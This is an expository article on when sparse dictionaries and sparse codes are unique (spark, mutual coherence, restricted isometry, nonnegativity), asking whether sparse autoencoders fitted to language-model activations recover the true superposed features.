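# When sparse dictionaries are unique, and whether sparse autoencoders recover superposed features

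## The problem of recovering superposed features

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what these vectors contain. Some entries track a single property of the text, such as whether it is in French or has an open parenthesis. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this makes the vectors harder to interpret. There is also little reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

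A popular hypothesis is that neural networks store more features than they have dimensions. Each feature has a direction in activation space rather than its own coordinate, the directions overlap, and only a few features are active on any one input. If so, an activation vector is a sum of a few terms from a large unknown set, and explaining it means finding both the set and the terms. Statisticians and neuroscientists have studied this problem, known as sparse dictionary learning, since the 1990s, and have theorems about when it has only one solution.

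### The generative model

The assumption about where the data come from fits on one line:

$$y = Ax + \text{noise}.$$

The activation vector $y$ has $n$ entries. The dictionary $A$ is a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and its columns are the atoms, one direction in activation space per feature. The code $x$ lists how strongly each of the $m$ atoms contributes. A code is $k$-sparse when at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero, and the positions of those entries form its support. An observer sees many samples of $y$ and never sees $A$ or $x$. (Some authors add a constant offset vector, which makes no difference to the argument.)

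A dictionary with more columns than rows is overcomplete, and the ones researchers fit to language models are very overcomplete. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) describes a layer of 512 neurons split into more than 4,000 features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fitted 16 million atoms to GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

A true feature is an atom of the dictionary that generated the data. In a synthetic test, the experimenter chooses the true features and can check the recovered ones against them, but in a language model the existence of true features is a hypothesis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) posit unknown "ground truth network features" and try to learn a dictionary that closely matches each one. That goal makes sense only if there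 is a fact about which directions those features are.

The model is much older than its use on language models. In the mid-1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted it to small patches of natural photographs, and the resulting atoms were Gabor functions, which look like short oriented stripes. A decade later the founders of compressed sensing studied the easier case in which $A$ is known, and showed that a $k$-sparse code with $m$ entries can be compressed to roughly $k\log(m/k)$ numbers and still be recovered. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when the data alone determine both the dictionary and the codes. They wanted to know how one brain region could recover a rich sparse representation that reached it through a small number of connecting neurons. Interpretability researchers had meanwhile speculated that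 artificial networks store more features than they have neurons, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model, an approach that Cunningham and colleagues describe as similar to their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed directly that small networks trained on synthetic data do store more features than they have neurons. By the end of 2023 several groups were fitting dictionaries to language models.

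### The linear representation hypothesis

Writing an activation as $Ax$ assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues break the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that the representation can be described in terms of independently understandable features. Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction and that active features add together. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. For example, whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its characters, but the hypothesis is that this feature appears in the activation vector as a multiple of a fixed direction.

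Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong reading of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak one, on which some features do. The strong reading looks false. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and some recurrent networks encode the position of a token in concentric shells. The weak reading has plenty of support, but each result covers one feature in one model, and almost nothing could refute it. The results also depend on what the experimenter counts as a feature. In a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) told black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%.

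Dictionary recovery needs something between the two readings. Most of each activation should be a sum of a few fixed directions, and the remainder should be small and unstructured enough to treat as noise. Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that assume linearity to justify linear tools, instead of testing it.

### Superposition, and three features in two dimensions

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using non-orthogonal directions, with few features active at once. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain only $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but exponentially many that are nearly orthogonal. Using more than $n$ directions causes interference, meaning that an active feature also registers faintly along every direction that overlaps with its own.

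Whether a network superposes features depends on how sparse they are, at least in small cases. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They call superposition a real phenomenon in these toy networks but add that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

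An example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is small enough to compute by hand. Put three atoms of length one in the plane at 120° to each other:

$$a_1=(1,0),\quad a_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad a_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Any two atoms have inner product $-\tfrac12$. If the coefficients are nonnegative, we can try to read the features back by taking the inner product of $y$ with each atom and applying the ReLU function, standard in neural networks, which sets negative values to zero.

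If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the inner products are $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and the ReLU returns $(1,0,0)$. This recovers the code exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the inner products are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-1)$, and the ReLU returns the right two features at half their true strength. If all three are active at equal strength, the atoms cancel and $y=0$. The activation is also zero when no features are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

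### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool that interpretability researchers most often use to estimate $A$ and $x$ together. It is a network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild activations from a sparse code. In the form that Gao and colleagues give for their baseline,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(y-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

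The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activation into one number per latent (a latent is a hidden unit of the autoencoder), and the ReLU zeroes the negative ones. What remains, $z$, is the estimate of the code. The decoder adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with these weights, so those columns are the learned dictionary. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts everything by gradient descent to lower the loss

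$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the absolute values in the code, pushes the code towards sparsity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same basic encoder and a loss with the same two parts.

Cunningham and colleagues trained an early variant in which the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. The encoder therefore takes the input's inner products with the atoms and applies a ReLU, which is the triangle calculation above with an adjustable threshold.

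Ideally we would penalise the number of active latents, but that count has no useful gradient, so we use the $L_1$ penalty instead. This penalty shrinks every positive coefficient towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with the TopK sparsifier, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then reconstruction error alone, and the experimenter sets $k$ directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach the desired sparsity.

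The learned dictionary can also be smaller than the number of latents, because some latents may stop firing during training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, as many as 90% did so when no countermeasures were used. Better initialisation and an extra loss term reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder can reach a low loss without recovering the underlying features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$, which could place an atom at every point of the space. It would reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent, but its dictionary would have no structure. Any claim of uniqueness therefore has to fix the number of atoms or penalise it.

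### What no method can recover

Some facts about $A$ are out of reach however good the data and the method are. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and $D$ an invertible diagonal matrix, which rescales them. As Hillar and Sommer write it,

$$Ax=(AD^{-1}P^{\top})(PDx).$$

The right-hand side is another dictionary with another code that produces the same $y$ and has exactly as many nonzero entries as the old code. So the data cannot determine the order of the atoms or their lengths. At best, the dictionary is essentially unique, meaning unique up to order and scale.

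In practice, researchers set the scale by convention. Cunningham and colleagues force every atom to have length one. They need this constraint because training could otherwise lower the $L_1$ penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients to match, without changing the reconstruction. Because the scale is a convention, comparisons between the activations of different latents depend on how the experimenter chose to scale the atoms, though a single latent's activations can be compared across inputs.

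Without sparsity, the situation is far worse. For any invertible $m\times m$ matrix $M$,

$$Ax=(AM)(M^{-1}x),$$

so, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, stress, every invertible mixing of the codes fits the data equally well. Elhage and colleagues have a good informal example of what is at stake. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. Yet as far as reconstruction goes, the pairs are interchangeable:

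$$x_1a_1+x_2a_2=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}(a_1+a_2)+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}(a_1-a_2).$$

Sparsity breaks the tie. An input about cats alone has $x_2=0$. It needs one atom from the first pair and two from the second.

Hillar and Sommer prove a general version of this. For $k$ smaller than $m$, an invertible matrix that turns every $k$-sparse code into a $k$-sparse code can only reorder and rescale the coefficients. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the counterpart for sparsity penalties that act on each coefficient separately, which allow only permutations and sign changes. The ReLU in an SAE also removes the sign changes, because it rules out negative coefficients.

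The word "every" in the theorem matters because real data contain only some of the possible codes. If cats and cars always appeared together in the training text, the sum and the difference would need no more active atoms than the originals, and sparsity would not favor either pair.

### Four separate questions

A claim that an SAE "found the model's features" bundles together four questions, and the answers can differ.

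1. Given the dictionary, is the code unique?
2. Given the data, is the dictionary essentially unique?
3. Does a particular training procedure find that dictionary?
4. Does the network compute with it?

Compressed sensing studies when the code is unique. Its conditions, such as spark and the restricted isometry property, depend on the dictionary and the number of active atoms, not on how the dictionary was obtained.

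The data may not determine the dictionary, even when each input has a unique code given the dictionary. In the example of three atoms in the plane, suppose that exactly two features are active on every input, at varying positive strengths. The atoms cut the plane into three wedges, and $y$ falls inside one of them. The atoms on that wedge's two edges are the active ones, so the code is unique among those with at most two active features. If all three atoms are rotated by ten degrees, they still cut the plane into three wedges and can rebuild every data point with at most two active features. The number of active features therefore gives no reason to prefer the original dictionary, though the distribution of strengths might. If only one feature were active at a time, the data would lie on three rays, and the directions of those rays would give the atoms.

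Even when the dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, and two runs from different random starts can end with different dictionaries. In synthetic experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, an iterative solver recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, so the problem was solvable. The dictionaries that SAEs learned still pointed in substantially wrong directions.

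A uniqueness theorem can't answer the question about the network's own computation, because the theorem takes only activations as input. Two networks could produce identical activations at some layer, and so yield the same dictionary, yet have entirely different later layers. Shi and colleagues therefore treat identifying a direction, establishing its causal role, and giving a faithful account of the mechanism as three separate claims.

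Evidence about whether a network uses a feature has to come from interventions. For example, Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, which mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. This is decent evidence that the feature's direction matters to the output, but weaker evidence that the direction is one of the network's own units, because removing a mixture of two such units would also change the predictions.

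## When a sparse code is unique for a known dictionary

Suppose an observer knows the true dictionary $A$ and wants to recover the sparse code behind an activation $y$. This is the easiest of the four questions, but recovery isn't always possible. With more atoms than dimensions, $Ax=y$ has infinitely many solutions, and more than one may be sparse. If two sparse codes fit $y$ equally well, no encoder can tell which features were active, even with the true dictionary.

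Two codes $x$ and $x'$ produce the same activation exactly when their difference $h=x-x'$ satisfies $Ah=0$. A null vector of $A$ is any nonzero $h$ that satisfies this equation. The null vectors depend only on the dictionary, and every condition in this section restricts which null vectors $A$ can have.

### The spark theorem

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Equivalently, it is the smallest number of nonzero entries in any null vector. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, introduced the term, though psychometricians already used nearly the same quantity under the name Kruskal rank, and coding theorists use a version of it to compute the minimum distance of a code. Their theorem is that every $k$-sparse code is the only $k$-sparse code for its activation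 exactly when

$$\mathrm{spark}(A)>2k.$$

To prove uniqueness, suppose the spark of $A$ exceeds $2k$, and let $x$ and $x'$ be $k$-sparse codes with $Ax=Ax'$. Their difference is in the null space of $A$ and has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Every nonzero vector in the null space has more than $2k$ nonzero entries, so the difference is zero and $x=x'$.

Now suppose the spark is $2k$ or less. Then some null vector $h$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Split these entries into two groups of at most $k$, let $u$ hold the first group, and let $v$ hold the second group with the signs reversed. Then $h=u-v$, so $Au=Av$, and $u$ and $v$ are two different $k$-sparse codes for the same activation.

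Any two of the three atoms at 120° from the previous section are linearly independent, but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for $k=1$. At $k=2$, uniqueness fails if coefficients may be negative. The codes $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$ give the same activation because $a_1+a_2=-a_3$.

Any code with fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(A)/2$ nonzero entries is the sparsest one for its activation, regardless of how it was found, even if it came from "a magic guess" (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010, *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*). Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, find this surprising because in most combinatorial problems one can check only that no small change improves a candidate. Here, an observer who knows the spark can verify a global optimum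 by counting nonzeros.

The spark is at most $n+1$, because any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are dependent. A matrix with independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability one. For example, a modest sparse autoencoder might have $n=768$ (the width of the residual stream in GPT-2 small), $m=4096$ and $k=40$ active latents. A generic dictionary of this shape has spark 769, so every code with up to 384 active features is unique, which is well above the 40 used here.

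This result may be less encouraging for sparse autoencoders than it sounds, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of atoms. With 16 million random atoms in 768 dimensions, the spark would still be 769 and the limit 384. The theorem only rules out different sparse codes producing exactly the same activation, and exact equality is easy to avoid.

Nor can anyone check the condition on a particular dictionary of this size. Confirming directly that the spark exceeds 80 means testing every set of 80 atoms out of 4,096, and there are about $10^{170}$ such sets. Bruckstein and colleagues note that evaluating the spark is at least as difficult as finding the sparsest solution, which is NP-hard in general. (NP-hard problems are ones for which no known algorithm runs in reasonable time on every large instance.)

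### Mutual coherence

Mutual coherence is a cheap substitute. For atoms of length one, it is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

$$\mu=\max_{i\neq j}|\langle a_i,a_j\rangle|.$$

For 4,096 atoms this takes about 8.4 million inner products, which a laptop computes in seconds.

Low coherence forces null vectors to have many nonzero entries. Let $h$ be a null vector with $p$ nonzero entries, and let $h_j$ be the largest in absolute value. Taking the inner product of $\sum_i h_i a_i=0$ with $a_j$ gives

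$$|h_j|=\Big|\sum_{i\neq j}h_i\langle a_i,a_j\rangle\Big|\le (p-1)\,\mu\,|h_j|,$$

so $p\ge 1+1/\mu$. The spark is therefore at least $1+1/\mu$, and every $k$-sparse code is unique when

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

For the three atoms at 120°, $\mu=\tfrac12$ and the bound gives a spark of at least 3, which is the exact value. In larger dictionaries, the bound is usually far below the true spark.

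The trouble is that an overcomplete dictionary can't have coherence as low as one would like. The Welch bound puts a floor under it:

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

The 120° atoms meet this floor exactly. For $n=768$ and $m=4096$, the floor is about 0.033, and the coherence condition becomes $k<15.9$. The condition therefore can't guarantee uniqueness beyond $k=15$ for any dictionary of this size. A guarantee at $k=40$ would require coherence below $1/79$, which the Welch bound rules out for 4,096 atoms in fewer than 2,474 dimensions.

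For random atoms, $\mu$ is well above the floor. The inner product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Among 8.4 million pairs, the largest inner product in absolute value is a little over five standard deviations from zero, so $\mu$ is about 0.2. The guarantee then covers only two or three active features.

Because coherence is a maximum, a single pair of nearly parallel atoms determines the guarantee for the whole dictionary. If one pair has inner product 0.9, the condition allows only $k=1$, even if the other 4,094 atoms overlap very little. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp loosened this condition by introducing cumulative coherence, which adds up the overlaps between one atom and a group of others instead of assuming that every overlap is as large as the largest.

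### Finding the code

A unique code isn't much use if finding it requires an exhaustive search. Two classical methods avoid this search, and the coherence condition guarantees that both find the code.

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one atom at a time:

1. Take the inner product of the residual (at first, $y$ itself) with every atom, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the active set.
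2. Refit the coefficients of all active atoms by least squares.
3. Subtract the fit from $y$ to get a new residual, and repeat until the residual is small enough.

This greedy method can return a code with $n$ terms even when a short one exists, and Bruckstein and colleagues refer to explicit examples. Under the coherence condition, its first choice is always a correct atom. Let $x_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of $y$ with $a_1$ is at least $|x_1|(1-(k-1)\mu)$ in absolute value, because the other $k-1$ active atoms can cancel at most $\mu|x_1|$ each. For an inactive atom it is at most $|x_1|k\mu$. The first bound exceeds the second exactly when $k<\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$. The new residual is still a combination of the same $k$ atoms, so the same argument applies at each later step. Refitting leaves the residual orthogonal to the atoms already chosen, so the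 method never picks one twice, and it finishes after $k$ steps.

Basis pursuit replaces the count of nonzeros with the $L_1$ norm:

$$\min_x\|x\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax=y.$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves. It returns the sparsest code if the weight of every null vector is spread widely enough. The same inner-product calculation as before gives $|h_j|\le\mu(\|h\|_1-|h_j|)$ for every entry of a null vector $h$, so no entry holds more than a fraction $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the total weight $\|h\|_1$. If $k<\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$, any $k$ entries together hold less than half. Moving from the true code $x$ to another code $x+h$ reduces the $L_1$ norm by at most the weight of $h$ on the support of $x$ and increases it by the weight of $h$ elsewhere, which is larger, so every other code has a larger norm than $x$.

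If we allow noise in basis pursuit and replace its constraint with a penalty, it minimises the same loss as a sparse autoencoder with the decoder held fixed. However, basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, whereas the autoencoder applies the same fixed encoder to all of them.

### Noise and the restricted isometry property

Real activations won't equal $Ax$ exactly, so assume $y=Ax+e$, where the noise $e$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. We can no longer expect an exactly unique code, so we ask whether two sparse codes that are far apart could produce nearly the same activation.

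Suppose $x$ is $k$-sparse and the observer picks the sparsest code $\hat x$ that reproduces $y$ to within $\varepsilon$. Then $\hat x$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries, because $x$ also reproduces $y$ to within $\varepsilon$. The difference $h=\hat x-x$ is therefore $2k$-sparse, and $\|Ah\|_2\le2\varepsilon$. How large $h$ can be depends on how much $A$ can shrink a $2k$-sparse vector.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) puts a number on this. The constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest number for which

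$$(1-\delta_k)\|x\|_2^2\le\|Ax\|_2^2\le(1+\delta_k)\|x\|_2^2$$

holds for every $k$-sparse $x$. If $\delta_{2k}<1$, no $2k$-sparse vector is a null vector, so the spark exceeds $2k$. Giryes and Elad (2013), in *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*, accordingly describe RIP as an extension of the spark to noisy data, and the argument above gives their error bound:

$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}}.$$

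RIP also guarantees that sparse codes can be found efficiently. Candès and Tao showed that if $\delta_{2k}$ is below about 0.41, basis pursuit finds every $k$-sparse code exactly, and its version for noisy data approximates every such code.

Random dictionaries satisfy RIP with high probability once

$$n\ge C\,k\log(m/k),$$

which is the previous section's compressed-sensing count, as Hillar and Sommer state it. Here $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$, $m$ or $k$. The number of dimensions needed is almost proportional to the number of active features and grows only logarithmically with the number of atoms, which is why superposition on a huge scale seems possible at all.

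For $m=4096$ and $k=40$, $k\log(m/k)$ is about 185. 768 dimensions is about four times that, but the 0.41 condition requires a larger multiple. An ordinary set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions has singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks codes) between roughly 0.68 and 1.32. Squaring the larger figure gives 1.75, so $\delta_{80}$ is at least 0.75. Rescaling the whole dictionary to balance the two ends lowers this only to 0.58. Candès and Tao's condition therefore fails at $k=40$ even for an ordinary set of atoms. Recovery may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

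Like the spark, RIP involves every set of $2k$ atoms, and Tillmann and Pfetsch proved in 2014 that computing its constants is NP-hard. A researcher can compute a trained autoencoder's coherence but can't certify its RIP constant. Checking only the supports that occur in the data is more practical. Spark, coherence and RIP are still standard material, and each has its own section in Lu's *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

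Coherence gives some protection against noise as well. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that sparse recovery is unstable in general, but that with low coherence the error is at most proportional to the noise. The error of the sparsest code satisfies

$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\mu(2k-1)}}.$$

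At the Welch floor for the 768-dimensional example, this allows an error of 2.4 times the noise at $k=5$ and 8.4 times at $k=15$. The guarantee for the noisy form of basis pursuit requires codes twice as sparse, so it holds only up to $k=7$.

Weakly active features are a further difficulty. Orthogonal matching pursuit provably finds the right support under noise only if

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu\,x_{\min}},$$

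where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero coefficient in absolute value. In the same example, noise of one tenth of $x_{\min}$ lowers the limit from 15 to 12. Noise of half $x_{\min}$ leaves no guarantee even for a single feature.

What about the wide gap between these limits and the spark limit of 384? Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten proved that the sparsest code is stable throughout the range where the spark makes it unique. Their bound is

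$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma_{2k}},$$

where $\sigma_{2k}$ is the smallest singular value of any set of $2k$ atoms. It is positive whenever the spark exceeds $2k$, so formally every unique code is also stable. However, $\sigma_{2k}$ can be tiny. At $k=384$ the relevant sets contain 768 atoms, and even an ordinary random set of that size has a smallest singular value of around $1/768$. The error could then be more than a thousand times the noise, and the worst set among all the possible ones would be far worse. At $k=40$ an ordinary set has a smallest singular value of 0.68. If no set were worse than that, the error would be at most three times the noise.

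This is also why the spark is a poor thing to measure on a trained dictionary. If a dictionary contains "cat", "car" and the normalised sum of the two, its spark is at most 3, because these three atoms are dependent. Moving the third atom slightly in a random direction removes the dependence, and the spark may jump to 769. But with any noise larger than that change, the observer still can't tell whether the composite atom or the two simple ones were active.

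Such dependencies can make the code wrong without harming the reconstruction. Giryes and Elad give an extreme example in which every atom is the same vector. Any single atom can then reconstruct the activation exactly, so there are as many one-term codes as atoms. The pair also tested a less extreme dictionary of 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions. Half the atoms were each a random combination of three atoms from the other half, so the spark was 4. Given random linear measurements of the signal, $L_1$ minimisation almost always returned the wrong code but usually still recovered the signal.

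### Worst cases and typical codes

Spark, coherence and RIP conditions give guarantees for every $k$-sparse code, including the hardest ones. Most codes are much easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with a random Gaussian dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its spark was 101, so codes with up to 50 nonzeros were unique. Its coherence was 0.424, so the coherence condition covered only $k=1$. They generated codes with random supports and Gaussian coefficients, running 100 trials at each sparsity level. Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both recovered the codes for every $k$ up to 26.

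Beyond that point, success fell away quickly. For basis pursuit with random dictionaries, this drop becomes perfectly sharp as the dimension grows: on one side of a threshold almost every code is recoverable, and on the other side almost none is. When $m$ is much larger than $n$, the threshold is near

$$k=\frac{n}{2\log(m/n)}.$$

For the 768-dimensional example this formula gives about 230, but the approximation is rough because there are only 5.3 times as many atoms as dimensions. The threshold from the exact curve is about 180, well above $k=40$. The greedy method is more sensitive to the strengths of the features. In Bruckstein and colleagues' experiments, it did slightly better than basis pursuit when the coefficients were Gaussian, but lost this advantage when they were all $+1$ or $-1$.

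The worst cases do occur, though, and are not just a product of loose proofs. *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) gives the example of a dictionary made of spikes (vectors with one nonzero entry) and sine waves. When $n$ is a perfect square, a comb of $\sqrt n$ evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of $\sqrt n$ sine waves. Both codes have the same sparsity, so a guarantee that covers every code in every dictionary with coherence this low cannot extend much beyond $\sqrt n$ nonzeros. For two orthonormal bases of 500 dimensions each, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten calculate that the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only up to 11 nonzeros. If the spark were as large as possible, uniqueness would extend to 250.

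The comb depends on a coincidence between the coefficients, so perturbing them at random eliminates the second sparse code. Tropp made this precise for generic codes, whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution. Let $S$ be the true support and $T$ a rival. The activations that $S$ can produce fill a $k$-dimensional subspace. If $T$ can produce only some of them, those form a lower-dimensional subspace, and a generic code on $S$ produces an activation in it with probability zero. Tropp shows that this excludes $T$ whenever $T$ has fewer atoms than the rank of the atoms in $S$ and $T$ combined.

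For a dictionary with spark 769, this condition rules out every other code with $k$ or fewer atoms if $k$ is at most 767. So almost every code with 767 active features, about twice the spark limit, is the sparsest code for its activation. This guarantee is unusable in practice because finding such a code would take an enormous search, and with slight noise many other sets of 767 atoms would fit about as well.

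Tropp's more useful result applies to dictionaries whose spark is unknown. It requires the coherence to be below a constant over $\log m$ and the atoms to form a tight frame, meaning that they cover all directions of the space evenly. If the support is a uniformly random set of at most $cn/\log m$ atoms, for some constant $c$, then with high probability a generic code on that support is the unique sparsest one. This limit on the support size is nearly proportional to $n$, a large improvement on $\sqrt n$. In the running example $n/\log m$ is about 92, but we can't tell whether $k=40$ qualifies without a value for $c$.

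Even when other codes exist, they may have to resemble the true one. Suppose a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions reached the Welch floor, and a signal has a generic code on 40 linearly independent atoms. Tropp's inequality then implies that any other 40-atom code for that signal uses at least 39 of the same atoms. Random atoms are too coherent for the inequality to guarantee any overlap at $k=40$.

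All these typical-case results assume random supports, but features in language don't activate at random. Tokens about French cooking activate groups of related features together, and the directions of those features may well overlap. A support made of 40 similar atoms is closer to a worst-case support than to a random one.

### Nonnegative codes

So far, coefficients could have either sign. A ReLU encoder produces only nonnegative codes, and a TopK encoder does too in practice, since the largest latents are normally positive. This restriction rules out some of the competing codes.

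Let $x$ and $x'$ be nonnegative $k$-sparse codes with $Ax=Ax'$. Their difference $h=x-x'$ is a null vector of $A$. It can be positive only where $x$ is active and negative only where $x'$ is active, so it has at most $k$ positive and at most $k$ negative entries. Conversely, any null vector with this property is the difference of two such codes. Nonnegative $k$-sparse codes are therefore unique among themselves exactly when every nonzero null vector has more than $k$ positive or more than $k$ negative entries. Uniqueness for signed $k$-sparse codes requires every nonzero null vector to have more than $2k$ nonzero entries, which is a stronger condition.

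For the three atoms at 120°, the null vectors are the multiples of $(1,1,1)$, so every nonzero null vector has three entries of the same sign. The difference between two nonnegative 2-sparse codes has at most two entries of each sign, so these codes are unique although the spark is only 3. Without the nonnegativity constraint, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$ give the same signal. At $k=3$ uniqueness fails even with the constraint, because three equally active atoms sum to zero, the same signal the zero code gives.

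The previous section's ReLU decoder halved the strengths in $(1,1,0)$, even though the activation determines the correct strengths. Least squares on the two active atoms would recover them.

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Sparse nonnegative solution of underdetermined linear equations by linear programming*, gave a geometric criterion for when linear programming, an efficient method, finds these codes. The convex hull of the atoms and the origin is a polytope. If every set of $k$ atoms spans a face of this polytope, then every nonnegative $k$-sparse code has the smallest coefficient sum among nonnegative codes for its activation, so a linear programme will find it. The converse also holds. With the 120° atoms, the polytope is a triangle and each pair of atoms spans an edge. For example, the code $(2,2,1)$ reproduces the same activation as $(1,1,0)$, but its sum is 5 instead of 2.

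Requiring codes to be nonnegative does not raise the worst-case limit for a large random dictionary. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, so many null vectors have 769 nonzero entries that some will have 385 of one sign and 384 of the other. Uniqueness is therefore still guaranteed for every code only up to 384 active features. In the typical case, nonnegativity raises Donoho and Tanner's threshold at this size from about 180 active features to about 240.

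Sometimes nonnegativity can make a code unique among all nonnegative codes, sparse or not. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations*, proved this for sufficiently sparse codes when some direction $w$ has a positive inner product with every atom. Taking the inner product of $y=Ax$ with $w$ gives

$$\langle w,y\rangle=\sum_j x_j\langle w,a_j\rangle,$$

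so every nonnegative code for $y$ has the same weighted sum. If only one code minimises that sum, there can be no other nonnegative code at all. The 120° atoms have no such direction, since they add up to zero, and 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions almost certainly don't either. For dictionaries like these, an encoder has to enforce sparsity as well as nonnegativity.

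## When the data determine the dictionary, and how many samples that takes

An interpretability researcher has activations $y_1,\dots,y_N$, each equal to $Ax_i$ for some $k$-sparse code $x_i$, and has to work out both the dictionary $A$ and the codes. We assume for now that there is no noise and that the researcher knows $m$ and $k$.

A rival solution consists of a matrix $B$ with $m$ columns and $k$-sparse codes $z_i$ such that $Bz_i=y_i$ for every sample. The dictionary is essentially unique if, in every rival solution, $B$ is $A$ with its atoms reordered and rescaled.

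A sample whose code has support $S$ lies in the span of the $k$ atoms in $S$, a $k$-dimensional subspace. There are $\binom mk$ such subspaces, one for each choice of $k$ atoms from $m$. When $k=1$ they are lines, and each line gives the direction of an atom. When $k=2$ they are planes, and an atom lies where two planes meet. The proofs below first identify subspaces and then intersect them to find the atoms.

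### The theorem of Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that $(k+1)\binom mk$ samples are enough under certain conditions. As Hillar and Sommer list them, the conditions apply to the true solution and the rival alike:

- The dictionary has spark greater than $2k$.
- Every code has exactly $k$ nonzero entries.
- Every set of $k$ atoms is the support of at least $k+1$ codes.
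- Any $k+1$ codes with the same support span $k$ dimensions.
- Any $k+1$ codes that do not all have the same support span $k+1$ dimensions.

Each support needs $k+1$ samples because any $k$ samples lie in some $k$-dimensional subspace, even if they came from different atoms. A further sample would lie in the same subspace only by coincidence, unless all $k+1$ came from the same $k$ atoms.

Half of these conditions concern the rival dictionary. Researchers can check the codes of a dictionary they have trained, but not those of every possible rival. For example, the theorem doesn't exclude a rival that sometimes uses only $k-1$ atoms.

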